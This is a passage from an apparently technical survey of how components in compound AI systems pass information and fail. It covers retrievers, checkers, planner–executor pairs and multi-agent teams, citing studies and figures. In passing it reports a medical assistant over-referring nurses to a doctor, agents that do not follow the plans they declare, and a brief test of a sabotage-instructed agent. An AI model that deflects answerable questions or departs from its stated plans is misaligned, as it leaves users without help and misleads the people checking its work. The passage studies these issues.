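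Cui and colleagues keep this cost low because their reward model needs only to know whether each final answer was right, which the training process records anyway. Ackermann and colleagues avoid new labels by reweighting the old comparisons. Each pair of answers gets the weight

(new probability of answer 1 ÷ old probability) × (new probability of answer 2 ÷ old probability)

If the current model is three times as likely as the early one to write the first answer and half as likely to write the second, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. This weighting beat standard methods on summarization and chatbot tasks. But a few large weights can make the estimate unreliable, and retraining the reward model after every update would take too much computation, so it is retrained only at intervals. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also lists the need for frequent refreshes as one of the main drawbacks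 of using reward models in reinforcement learning.

Another option is to train a component on artificial inputs that are at least as bad as the real ones. ZeroSearch trains with a language model that imitates a search engine and returns worse documents as training goes on. The choice of artificial inputs matters. When Mohsin and colleagues trained their checker only on faults made by fixed rules, it caught 66% of a fresh set of faults. With faults written by a strong language model, it caught 85%.

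Training a component on a neighbor's outputs can also tie it to that neighbor. Suppose the retriever's third passage is usually irrelevant, and the writer learns to ignore it. If a better retriever later supplies a useful third passage, the writer will ignore that too until somebody retrains it on new data. If both components keep learning, each keeps changing the other's inputs. The same problem affects hierarchical agents in which a manager directs a worker that is still learning.

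Mohsin and colleagues' results suggest that a trained component can depend only weakly on the component it is paired with. They paired trained and untrained versions of the fixer, which writes the fixes, with trained and untrained versions of the checker. Training the checker raised the share of issues resolved by 4.6 percentage points with the untrained fixer and 4.5 with the trained one, so its benefit hardly depended on which of the two it worked with. Both fixers came from the same base model, though, and a fixer from another model family might make mistakes that this checker misses.

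## Information that does not pass between components

A developer can train a component on exactly the kind of input it will receive, and the component can still fail because a fact it needs never arrives, or arrives and has no effect. Suppose one paper in the research assistant's library warns that the supplement is dangerous with blood thinners, but the final answer leaves this out. The warning could have been lost in three ways:

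- **The interface cannot carry it.** The retriever passes on only the first 200 words of each paper, and the warning comes later.
- **The sender does not send it.** The interface has room for the warning, but the retriever picks another passage.
- **The receiver does not use it.** The warning is in the writer's input, and the writer ignores it.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, name three requirements for communication: sufficiency, selection and utilization. Each calls for a different repair when it is not met, and widening the interface helps only with sufficiency. Chu and Shen tested all three on small artificial problems for which they could calculate the best possible answer.

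### What an interface cannot carry

In one of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which was delivered. Both types are equally common. If the agents exchange only their estimates of the probability that the order is correct, each reports 50% whatever it has seen. Both estimates are accurate, and together they are useless. The loss is

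uncertainty given the messages − uncertainty given everything the senders know = 1 bit − 0 bits = 1 bit

which is the whole answer to a yes-or-no question. Naming the connectors would have settled it.

The same interface can be adequate for another task. Suppose a machine is faulty half the time, and three agents each read a separate sensor that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports a 70% probability of a fault, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. Someone who saw all three sensors would calculate the same probability.

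Language models behaved much as this theory predicts. On a sensor task of this kind, combining the probabilities reported by two Qwen models gave the exact answer for all 32 possible patterns of readings. When the agents checked products against orders, combining their probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and in all 60 when the agents passed on the specifications instead.

The general limit is the data-processing inequality. It says that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it was made from, and that nothing the receiver does to the message can add any. If Y is the answer, C the material and M a message based only on C, then

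information in M about Y ≤ information in C about Y

The best possible reader of the material does at least as well as the best possible reader of a message written from it, because anyone with the material could write the same message and then do whatever the receiver would have done with it.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) argue that splitting a problem among agents should not help if one model could see all the information. They tested single models and teams on questions that require linking several facts, and gave each the same total number of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, single models averaged 39.0%, chains of agents 37.6% and debating agents 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, too few for much reasoning, single models did worse than both. The largest exception at 500 tokens was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 60.0% alone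 and 66.0% as a chain on one set of questions. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's visible reasoning stopped well short of the limit when it worked alone, so the chain may have reasoned more.

The inequality applies to the best possible reader, but real models often read long inputs badly. A short message from a component that has filtered out irrelevant material can therefore be more useful to them than the original, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. The inequality also doesn't apply if the sender adds new information, for example by running a search. *PACE* (2026) lists divided contexts and parallel external tools among the conditions under which several agents can avoid the bound.

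Developers can sometimes avoid the loss by bypassing the narrow interface and sending the original material directly. The research assistant's writer, for example, receives the user's question, so it doesn't have to reconstruct it from the planner's queries. The same remedy worked in the pipelines that Bu and colleagues studied.

### What the sender leaves out

A wide interface can still be too narrow if the sender has no information about what the receiver needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent has an error code and another has a manual with a yes-or-no decision for each code. If the manual has 64 entries and the second agent doesn't have the code, it has to send all 64 bits to be sure of including the right one. If the first agent starts by sending the code, the exchange takes only 7 bits, 6 for the code and 1 for the decision.

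With 64 tokens for messages, both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the agent with the code sent it first. When the agent with the manual instead sent as many entries as would fit, they answered 74 correctly. Sending the code first gave no advantage when both agents knew it from the start, or when a compact encoding let the whole manual fit.

A question-and-answer arrangement works only if the agent asks. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and the arrangement got 35 answers right, against 37 for sending entries blindly. Failing to ask was far more common than withholding information in the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted, and it may be more common in general. Groups of models may also keep discussing what every member knows without mentioning facts that only some members know.

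### What the receiver does not use

Chu and Shen also gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a complete manual of 1,024 entries in compact form. The model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, and all 25 with a limit of 32,768. The manual left nothing out, but the model needed many reasoning tokens to interpret it.

A typical vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns patches of an image into vectors, and a language model, which answers questions about the image. Developers usually train the two separately, add a small connector that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model accepts, and then fine-tune some or all of the system.

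Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested whether six such models used the output of their image encoders. For each question, software located the relevant part of the image and blurred it. If the question was whether there was a spoon, for example, it blurred the spoon. Zhang then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. On three sets of image questions, they hardly changed in 40% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the set.

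To test whether the blur was too faint for the encoders to register, Zhang took 83 cases in which one model, Qwen3-VL, had barely reacted, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's vectors to tell blurred images from clean ones. The classifiers were right 72% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but the models' top answers changed in only 2% to 11% of the same cases. In a control group of cases where Qwen3-VL had reacted, the classifiers were right 86% to 91% of the time and the answers changed much more often.

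Zhang subtracts the share of changed answers from the classifier's accuracy and reports gaps of 0.66 to 0.71 across the models. These gaps are hard to interpret because the classifier would score 0.5 by guessing even if the encoder's output contained no relevant information. The choice of cases also guaranteed that Qwen3-VL's answers would rarely change. The results for the other five models are better evidence because Zhang did not use their answers to select the cases. Their answers changed in only 6% to 11% of cases.

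A bigger difficulty is that a blur can be detectable without hiding the answer. A blurred spoon may still be recognizable as a spoon, and then the model should give the same answer. Insensitivity also didn't always go with more mistakes. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL was wrong in 10.5% of its least sensitive cases and none of its most sensitive ones, but on another set it was wrong in 15% of the least sensitive and 25% of the most sensitive.

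*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by testing whether the unused information would have given the right answer. In one task, the model is given a picture and must choose which of two others shares its artistic style. LLaVA-OneVision was right 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then ignored the model's written answer and chose the picture whose image vectors, stored inside the language model, were most similar to those of the first picture. In 33.3% of all cases, the vectors gave the right answer and the model was wrong, while the reverse happened in 6.0%. The vectors alone were therefore right about 81% of the time.

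Some of those extra right answers would have come by luck, since the model was wrong in 46.2% of cases and guessing would have been right in half of those, or 23.1% of all cases. But the vectors gave clearly more right answers than that, and they were already inside the language model, so the information had crossed the interface.

Some information was also lost before it reached the language model. The original encoder did better than the fine-tuned encoder and connector on all six tests of visual information. The language model improved on the connector's results but still did worse than the original encoder on three of the tests. Because Liu and colleagues measured the fine-tuned vectors after the connector, it isn't clear whether the fine-tuning or the connector caused the loss.

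### Language models that repair what they receive

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) found that language models can make up for poor visual features. The study tested how well the models could identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, from the vectors for that part of the image. A small patch of fur is hard to identify on its own, so the vectors for the ear normally draw on those for the rest of the cat through self-attention.

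The researchers blocked this exchange between the part and its surroundings in the language model, the encoder, or both. Blocking it in the language model alone made little difference, because the exchange had already happened in the encoder. Blocking it in both components made identification collapse. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the language model recovered most of the loss, especially in the largest system, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters.

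This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the vectors for the rest of the cat still reached the language model, which could combine them with those for the ear. The largest language model recovered fully when the researchers blocked the last 6 of the encoder's 24 layers, but blocking the last 18 did about as much damage as blocking all 24. This suggests that the language model couldn't replace some of the basic visual processing. Smaller language models recovered less.

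The two findings are compatible, because Takishita and colleagues measured what the language model could represent internally, and Zhang measured whether its answer changed. The model's ability to repair poor features might explain some of Zhang's results, since a model that can infer a blurred object from its surroundings should give the same answer.

A language model also doesn't necessarily learn to use visual methods on problems given as text. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums, and asked them to count each shape. Vision-language models did well when they saw the drawing, but with only the code they did no better than the language models they were built from. Training a vision-language model to predict, from the code, the internal vectors it would have had with the drawing improved its counts, even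 though the training didn't include counting.

### Team theory and the collaboration tax

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses team theory, which the economist Jacob Marschak set out in 1955, to work out how much performance two models should lose when information is divided between them. In team theory, a team is a group whose members have the same goal but different information. Its loss from decentralization is the difference between what one decision-maker with all the information could achieve and what the team achieves. In the connector example, a person who sees both connectors is always right, while two agents who can't communicate can do no better than guess, so the loss is 0.5. One message naming a connector reduces the loss to zero.

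A perfect decision-maker with all the information would do at least as well as a team whose members each hold part of it, because it could always imitate the team. Real models are imperfect, so a pair can sometimes beat a single model.

The study's measure for a model M on a task T is

tax(M, T) = average score of one M with the whole problem − average score of two copies of M with part of it each

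The two copies exchange text messages until one declares the task finished or they reach 50 exchanges. Another language model then extracts the final answer, and a program scores it from 0 to 1. Each average covers 50 runs.

Sun and colleagues built 32 tasks that a single capable model should find easy, and divided each so that neither half was enough to solve it. The 11 spatial tasks include mazes in which each agent sees about half the cells. The 11 relational tasks include questions about a family tree whose parent–child links are split between the agents. The 10 constraint tasks include scheduling meetings when each agent knows the availability of half the participants. The design extends an earlier experiment by Davidson and colleagues, which used a single divided maze.

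The researchers tested 11 models from seven providers. They also ran a control in which one model received both partial views and had to combine them alone. This separates the difficulty of combining the views from the difficulty of doing so through conversation.

| Average score across 11 models | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One model, whole problem | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
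| One model, both partial views | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Two copies, one view each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |
| Collaboration tax | 0.322 | 0.200 | 0.129 |
| Share of the tax not due to combining views | 85% | 86% | 80% |

A single model lost no more than 0.05 when it had to combine the views. Sun and colleagues attribute the remaining 80% to 86% of the tax to coordination. Their category is broader than coordination failure as defined earlier, which covers only losses that the same components could avoid. Part of the remainder may come from the difficulty of keeping track of a long conversation, which would also affect a single model.

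GPT-4o mini averaged only 0.575 when working alone, so the weaker models' trouble in pairs may come partly from limited ability to solve the problems.

### Four ways the conversations failed

Sun and colleagues identified four steps that failed conversations tended to miss. The interface was rarely the obstacle, since many of the maps had only 49 cells and an agent could have copied its whole view into one message.

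In a street-map task, one Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped rows and columns when describing its own view, so it reported walls that did not exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned a route around them.

**Asking for missing facts.** Two GPT-4o mini agents each had six clues to a logic puzzle. They took turns announcing clues and drawing conclusions, but never asked each other for a particular fact. They stopped after seven turns with one of the puzzle's 12 entries correct.

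**Combining the views.** Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents in a maze agreed on a first step to the right and then declared the task finished, though neither had described the whole maze.

In another maze, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map and then proposed a route through a wall marked on it. It ended the task in the same message, so its partner had no chance to check the route.

A language model labeled every conversation for these four steps. Its agreement with the majority of four human experts was substantial for the first three steps and moderate for the fourth. About 67% of failed runs lacked at least two of the steps, and 13% lacked none.

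Such labels show only which steps go with success, so the researchers also changed the prompt. They told agents to give a source for every factual claim, ask a specific question early on, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and wait for the other agent to recompute it. These instructions recovered 38% of the tax, with a 95% margin of 14 points either way. They recovered most on the constraint tasks (52%) and least on the spatial ones (27%). The models were unchanged, so this portion of the loss was a coordination failure. (Another comparison in the paper, over 31 tasks, shows a fairly small rise in the pairs' average score, from 0.402 to 0.439.)

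In the labels, failure to combine the views was the best single predictor of the tax, but removing the instruction to combine them made little difference. The remaining instructions still recovered 36%, compared with only 10% when the instruction to recompute the answer was removed instead. The margins of error are wide, but checking the answer by recomputing it seems to help more than its correlation with success would suggest.

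### Stronger models lose less

The weakest models lost about half of their solo score when they worked in pairs. GPT-5's score fell only from 0.994 to 0.932, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.945 to 0.869. On constraint tasks, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than the same models alone.

Sun and colleagues report that the loss shrinks without exception as models become more capable. But they rank the models by their average results in the same experiment rather than by an independent measure of ability, which makes the consistent trend less impressive. The broad trend still seems real, and since most of these models are more than a year old, the strongest current ones may well lose less on these tasks.

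For strong models, the tax can also depend on how the solo test works. The test let the single model review and revise its answer because a conversation gives a pair several passes over the problem. This review raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's solo score from 0.899 to 0.945. Without it, the model's tax would have been about 0.03 instead of 0.08. The review made almost no difference to GPT-5.

### Text or vectors

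Language models usually communicate in text, which carries much less information than their internal states. *Beyond tokens* (2026), which proposes a framework for exchanging vectors instead, calculates that one token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, because the model picks it from a limited vocabulary. The internal state behind that choice may consist of thousands of numbers, and the paper estimates that reducing it to a token compresses it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Two models also have to process the text, one to write it and the other to read it.

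These figures describe capacity, and much of an internal state may be irrelevant to the receiver. A text message can also run to many tokens. The 64-entry manual contains only 64 bits, which four or five tokens could hold in principle. For many tasks, the sender's choice of what to write is therefore more likely to cause problems than the limited capacity of text.

*Planner and Executor* (Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of interface directly. The planner was LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with blanks or noise and refines many positions in parallel instead of writing one token after another. The executor was Llama-3.2-3B, an ordinary language model that read the question and the plan and gave the answer.

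In one version, the planner wrote its plan as text. In the other, a small network called a projector converted the planner's internal vectors into vectors the executor could take as input. The researchers froze both language models and trained only the projector, using 35,000 examples and the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on science questions (ARC-Easy), mathematics of increasing difficulty (DART-1, DART-5 and the AIME contest) and general knowledge (MMLU).

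| Test | Executor alone | With a text plan | With a vector plan of 64 positions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Easy | 87.5 | 90.5 | 85.0 |
| DART-1 | 44.5 | 53.5 | 78.5 |
| DART-5 | 36.5 | 27.0 | 54.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| MMLU | 54.0 | 52.5 | 52.0 |

A text plan lowered the executor's score on DART-5, while a vector plan raised it greatly. Longer vector plans raised the AIME score to 14.0%, but the longest, with 256 positions, lowered the MMLU score to 15.5%.

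Berrayana and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's clumsy text misled the executor. They checked this by swapping models. With text plans, replacing the planner fixed more failures than replacing the executor did. With vector plans, the executor became the main source of errors. This fits the idea that the planner had useful information that it couldn't express in text.

But the comparison changes the training as well as the interface. The vector interface was trained on correct answers, including answers to ARC and DART questions, while the text interface had no training. On DART-5, the planner alone scored 15.0% and the executor alone 36.5%, so a score of 54.0% suggests that the projector may have learned something about solving the problems as well as translating between the models. This objection applies less to the AIME result because the training included no AIME questions,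 although it did include mathematics problems from DART. A fairer test would give the text version similar training, for example by teaching the planner to write plans that this executor can use.

Berrayana and colleagues acknowledge that vector interfaces also prevent people from reading what passes between components. With a text plan, a developer can see whether the planner made a mistake or the executor misread a good plan, and can correct the plan by hand and run the executor again. Nushi and colleagues' captioning experiment relied on such corrections. Sun and colleagues could find the swapped rows and columns because the agents had written them down. With vectors, a developer can still replace components and compare scores to find which one to suspect, but cannot see what went wrong.

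When a planner sends its plan to the executor as text, a person can read everything the executor received and check it for a missing warning or an invented fact, though the text may not show why the planner produced that plan. If the plan is a vector, a person needs another tool to interpret it, and that tool may introduce errors.

Vector interfaces are also harder to build and maintain. The projector fits one planner to one executor, so replacing either model would probably mean retraining the projector. It also needs access to both models' internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

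## Strong components paired with weak ones

Sun and colleagues paired copies of the same model in their experiments, but many compound AI systems combine stronger and weaker models, usually to save money. An expensive model may plan while a cheap one carries out the steps, or a cheap model may write while an expensive one checks.

A difference in strength does little harm as long as each component can do the work it receives. In an example from *AgentCollab* (2026), a small model does most of a web search and calls in a large one when it gets stuck. The pair finds nearly as much as the large model would alone, at a lower cost.

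Whether a capability gap appears depends partly on how the sender divides the work. Suppose a planner sends steps to a small executor that completes 98% of simple steps but only 40% of complicated ones. If the planner can replace one complicated step with three simple ones, the chance of success rises from 40% to 0.98³, or about 94%. If the step can't be divided, only a stronger executor will help.

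The size of the capability gap also matters. In *Tandem* (2026), a large model writes guidance for a small one, and the small model gains most when it is moderately weaker than the large one. A very small model may be unable to follow the guidance, while one nearly as strong as the large model may gain little from it.

### Plans the executor cannot carry out

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave web agents plans based on experts' annotations to rule out bad planning as a cause of failure. The agents attempted 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. GPT-5 nano completed every step of only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded on 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. GPT-5 nano also judged the results, including its own. About a third of GPT-5 nano's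 actions left the page unchanged, and when it went directly to a web address, the page did not exist about a third of the time.

When the models' own plans split a step into finer ones, a previously impossible step became executable about 70% of the time, but splitting steps that were already compact could do harm.

A low score doesn't always mean that the executor is too weak. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 divided problems into subtasks for GPT-4o mini. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

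| Arrangement | School mathematics | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 90.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4.1 plans, GPT-4o mini executes | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| The same pair with a general checker | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| The same pair with VeriMAP | 93.6 | 41.2 |

GPT-4o mini could solve most of the school problems, but its score fell by a third when it followed a stronger planner's instructions. Xu and colleagues' proposed system, VeriMAP, requires the planner to name every output, specify its format and write tests for each subtask. The executor retries when a test fails, and the planner revises the plan if the retries also fail. Even without revised plans, the pair solved 89.2% of the school problems. The models were the same throughout, so most of the original loss was a coordination failure.

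On these two sets, though, VeriMAP did little better than GPT-4.1 alone and generally cost more than a single agent. A developer with access to GPT-4.1 would therefore have had little reason to delegate this work.

### Evidence the writer cannot use

MAM-AI answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. It runs offline on an Android device because clinics there can't rely on a connection. A retriever with 300 million parameters picks three passages from 87 clinical guidelines, and Gemma 4 E4B, a generator with about 4 billion parameters, writes an answer with citations.

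In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) replaced an older retriever, Gecko, with a better one, EmbeddingGemma, and tested both on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya. Precision is the share of the three retrieved passages that contain anything useful. Key-fact recall is the share of facts in an expert's answer that also appear in the system's answer, with half credit for partial mentions.

| Retriever | Precision | Key-fact recall, original prompt | Key-fact recall, new prompt |
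|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 0.178 | 0.328 |
| Gecko | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.268 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.396 | 0.126 | 0.279 |

With the original prompt, precision rose by 12.6 percentage points and recall hardly changed. The generator's recall was highest when it received no passages. One suspected cause was that it told the nurse to see a doctor in about a third of cases. The new prompt cut this to 3% and roughly doubled recall, but the generator still did better without retrieval.

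Ren mainly blames the small generator's use of the passages, but some of the other results make this doubtful. When Ren supplied passages already graded as highly relevant, only about 3% of Gemma's answers were judged to contradict them or add unsupported claims, much the same as for a 397-billion-parameter model. Retrieval also hurt larger models more. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with physician-written grading criteria, the loss grew from 0.01 with the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.10 with a 33-billion-parameter one. If the generator's weakness were the main cause, the loss should have shrunk as models got larger.

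The passages may be a large part of the problem. Their average relevance on the Kenyan cases was only 2.13 on a scale from 0 to 6. A larger model can answer more medical questions correctly without the passages, so relying on one that is merely on topic can reduce its accuracy more. This resembles the mismatch between relevance and usefulness described earlier at least as much as it resembles a capability gap.

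Two nearly identical questions about the same pregnant patient show how much the answer depends on the retrieved passages. When the question used the phrase "severe nausea", the retriever found a section on treatment, and the answer included the names of several drugs. When the question used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the retriever found a definition and a study exercise from a textbook, and the answer was only that the patient would get "an antiemetic".

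Skipping retrieval when the passages are poor would help, but Ren found no reliable signal for when to do so. In a test with another small generator, Gemma 3n, the retriever's similarity scores were no better than chance at predicting whether the passages would improve an answer.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, makes a stronger claim about small models, that those with up to 7 billion parameters missed 85% to 100% of the questions they could not answer alone, even when given a passage counted as containing the answer. But a passage counted if it contained the right words, whether or not it answered the question, and many of the matches were probably coincidences, such as the right year in an unrelated article. The library held only about 2% of Wikipedia, yet it had a matching passage for 75.6% of the questions, while the best retriever found one among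 its top 20 results for only 22.9%. A model only slightly larger, Qwen3-8B, can make good use of evidence. Its accuracy rose greatly in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier when it was given passages that people had approved.

### Answers the checker cannot judge

A checker that doesn't change can still fall behind if the writer improves, because a stronger writer's errors are harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues also found that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. This works badly on problems the checker can't solve. On hard problems, checkers had made a mistake in their own solution in 39.1% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer.

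A stronger checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, checkers' accuracy leveled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. With strong writers, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither improved the results by more than about ten percentage points. A developer could save money in such cases by using the smaller model or skipping the check.

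*Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests step-by-step checking of difficult mathematics, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 labeled nearly everything correct and failed to find the errors of stronger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best checkers in the test, were also better at spotting Sonnet 4's errors than each other's. A gap between a strong model and a weak checker is easy to miss because the wrong answers the checker approves look like right ones, whereas an executor that can't use a website leaves the task undone.

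### Strong models that go along with weak ones

A strong component can also lose its advantage by accepting a weaker one's mistakes. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four models discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. They measured the shortfall as

(best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

so a team that scores 60 when its best member scores 80 has a shortfall of 25%. On five benchmarks the shortfall ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%.

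In one task, teams of agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht, and only one agent, the expert, had the US Coast Guard's reasoning. Even when the others knew which agent was the expert, the team ranked the items worse than the expert did alone, so identifying the expert was not the main difficulty. The transcripts show that agents compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's. Larger teams did worse than smaller ones.

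The voting rule must account for some of the loss, since an expert who is right has only one vote in four. The loss is a coordination failure because a developer who knows which model is best could avoid it by letting that model decide. Letting one model decide has a drawback, though, because teams that compromised were also hard to mislead, and an agent instructed to sabotage the work did little damage.

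Mixing models can lower accuracy even when the models are similar in size. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% on a set of mathematics problems after debating. When copies of Llama-3.1-8B replaced five of them, the score fell to 33.7%.

Stronger models seem better at resisting a majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models went along with a unanimous majority in 13.3% of cases when they answered directly, and in 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it, so a strong model should be least likely to conform where it has a clear advantage over its partners.

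### Who speaks first in a shared maze

Sun and colleagues' work on the collaboration tax grew out of an experiment with mazes. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on mazes of six by six cells. They first gave each model the whole map, then two copies of the map with different cells hidden. Finally they gave one copy to each of two agents, who had to agree on every move. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the agents end up *b* steps from the goal, the score is

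(a − b) / a

Reaching the goal scores 1, and stopping halfway along an eight-step route scores 0.5.

Half of the models solved nearly every maze when they saw the whole map. About a third did significantly worse when given two partial maps, and almost all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. The drop was especially large in distilled models, small models trained to imitate larger ones. GPT-5 nano, for example, fell far behind GPT-5.

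Davidson and colleagues suggest that distillation loses some of the skills needed for collaboration. That is possible, but small distilled models are weaker in many ways, which could also explain why they collaborate poorly. Size alone can't explain it, because Grok-3-mini, reportedly designed as a small model rather than distilled, did better in pairs than the larger Grok-3. A firmer test would compare distilled and undistilled models that perform equally well alone.

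The order of speaking mattered in mixed pairs. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 opened, it defined a coordinate system, described its map and asked for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, it explained the symbols on its map but did not define a coordinate system or clearly say where it was starting. o3 then partly copied this style and planned one move at a time without trying to establish the whole map. Although o3 could veto any bad move, the pair never did as well as two copies of o3. The strong models in Choi and colleagues' experiments similarly took on a weak predecessor's habits.

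Davidson and colleagues turned this into a method they call relay inference, in which a strong model takes the first few turns and a weak one then replaces it. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the scores of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At that point o3 had seen only its own half of the maze, so it could not have revealed the route. Bringing o3 in later to help two weak models worked less well, especially when they had already been talking for longer.

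GPT-4.1 mini can solve these mazes alone, and one good message from a partner restored much of the performance it lost in conversation. Its trouble therefore looks more like a failure to coordinate than a lack of ability. A written instruction to agree on coordinates first might work as well, without the cost of the stronger model.

### Plans that agents declare and do not follow

An executor can also fail to follow a plan when it is as capable as the planner. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had the same model write a plan and then carry it out in a standard ReAct loop. They counted a plan as followed if its steps occurred in the declared order, even if other actions came in between. On three benchmarks of household tasks in a text world, web browsing and software repair, agents followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs. On the household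 tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

These counts are rough. The program that matched steps to actions agreed only modestly with human annotators (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34), though the annotators agreed with each other hardly better (0.35). An agent can also be sensible to leave its plan if it finds something unexpected.

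Oota and colleagues then built executors that enforce a plan's structure during execution. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the household tasks, the best one raised success from 48% to 92%. It wrote several plans, tried each and picked the best result, so it also had more attempts. An executor that divided the task into subgoals for separate workers reached 84%, while one that followed a fixed plan without revising it reached only 56%, which suggests that following the plan explains only part of the gain. A language model's ratings of the plans barely predicted success, with correlations of at most 0.18, so a plan that reads well may still suit its executor badly.

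In robots, the plan may add little to the executor's other inputs. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) notes that an executor that also receives the camera image and the instruction can learn to ignore the planner's waypoints, especially if each scene in training led to only one endpoint.

### Telling the planner what its executor can do

One remedy is to describe the executor to the planner. The planner's prompt in *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes the robot's physical form, its available actions and what it can do with each object. Because such descriptions can be incomplete or out of date, some systems report what the executor did. In *LogLook* (2026), GPT-6 Astra directs a robot and receives a record of how low the gripper went and how far it opened during each stretch of movement. Aghzal and colleagues found that web agents' plans became more executable after one attempt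 had shown the agents how the site worked, even though the plans resembled experts' plans less closely.

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh et al., 2026) goes further and moves the planning from the language model to an ordinary program. The model turns a request into goals, such as a weather forecast for Nice on Tuesday. The program reads the tool catalog to find out what each tool needs and returns, then searches for the shortest workable sequence of tool calls. A forecast needs coordinates, for example, so the program puts the city lookup first. The language model then fills in the details, and the program rejects any call whose requirements aren't met.

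Some of their tasks have tools that work only in certain conditions. Sending a message, for instance, requires the phone's cellular service to be on. On these tasks the small model gpt-oss-20b scored as follows:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary agent | 62.8 |
| Ordinary agent with the rules in its prompt | 79.6 |
| Full system, with the language model writing the plan | 70.7 |
| Full system, with the program writing the plan | 98.4 |

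Giving the agent the rules recovered nearly half of the 35.6 points between the ordinary agent and the full system. So information helps, but a weak planner doesn't always apply it. The third row suggests that enforcing a weak planner's plan can be worse than letting the agent act without one. In that version, a plan that was still invalid after one repair ended the turn, while the ordinary agent could keep trying. The best result also depended on rules the researchers wrote by hand.

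### Whether better models will close the gaps

Shrestha and colleagues' other results support the view that these problems are temporary. Across four benchmarks, letting the language model write the plan lowered scores by between 4.4 and 16.8 points with gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B. With the stronger GPT-5 mini, scores fell by at most 4.8 points, and on one measure there was no real difference. The collaboration tax also shrank as models improved. Most of the models in these experiments are well behind the best current ones, so today's systems may handle many of the same tasks without trouble.

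Improving only one component is less promising. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the stronger o3 as planner, without VeriMAP's tests and formats, the pair's score on school mathematics rose only from 57.2% to 57.8%. On the olympiad problems it more than doubled, from 21.4% to 47.8%, but o3 alone solved 58.6%. AgentFlow also gained only modestly from a much stronger planner. In *PEAR*, a better executor did not make up for the weak planner, and with a strong planner the choice of executor mattered less. Improving the writer also makes the checker's job harder.

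Developers also have reasons to keep weak components when stronger ones exist. Ren estimates that replacing MAM-AI's generator with a model of about 30 billion parameters would raise key-fact recall by 0.14 and halve the rate of harmful answers. But a model that size needs a server, and the clinics can't count on a connection to one.

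## Partners that share no conventions

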